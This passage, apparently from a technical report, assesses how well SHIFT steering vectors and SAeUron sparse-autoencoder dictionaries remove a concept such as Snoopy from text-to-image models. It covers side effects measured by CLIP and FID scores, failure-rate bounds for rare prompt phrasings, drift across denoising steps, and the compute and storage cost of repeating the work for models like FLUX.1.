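SHIFT would narrowly fail the side-effect test. CLIP scores can also miss changes. The score for dogs fell by only 0.3, but the steered dog pictures had an FID of 65 relative to the originals, so a reviewer should compare some pairs by eye. For the rare phrasings, 80 pictures are too few to establish a very low failure rate, because the true rate could be as high as 3.7% even if none of them failed. The company should also add optimised attack prompts, which Konovalova and colleagues did not test.

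Drift should be tested separately because a direction that works at the first step may not work later. SHIFT's directions changed noticeably over Schnell's four steps, but this did little harm. Editing only the first two steps lowered the Snoopy score to 18.8, almost as low as editing all four did (18.7), while editing only the last two left it at 26.5. The text tokens have most of their influence early on. A dictionary trained on image tokens may behave differently, so the company should check at each noise level that the chosen features still respond to Snoopy.

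The company would have to repeat much of the work for every new model. SAeUron's two dictionaries took about 28 and 59 hours to train on one graphics processor. Storing all the activations for one of them, from 81,600 prompts and 50 steps, would take about 2.7 terabytes. For one FLUX.1 block, with 4,096 image tokens and 28 steps, activations from the same number of prompts would take about 58 terabytes, so the company would have to train on a sample of tokens or process the activations as they arrive. It would also have to search for a block again, check its detectors on the new model's pictures, and pay for test images and human review.

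Each new concept also requires more computation, storage or testing. Making a SHIFT vector takes 8 to 16 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the number of prompt pairs, and the vector occupies about 240 megabytes. One dictionary can serve many concepts, but each concept still needs its own features, strength setting and tests.
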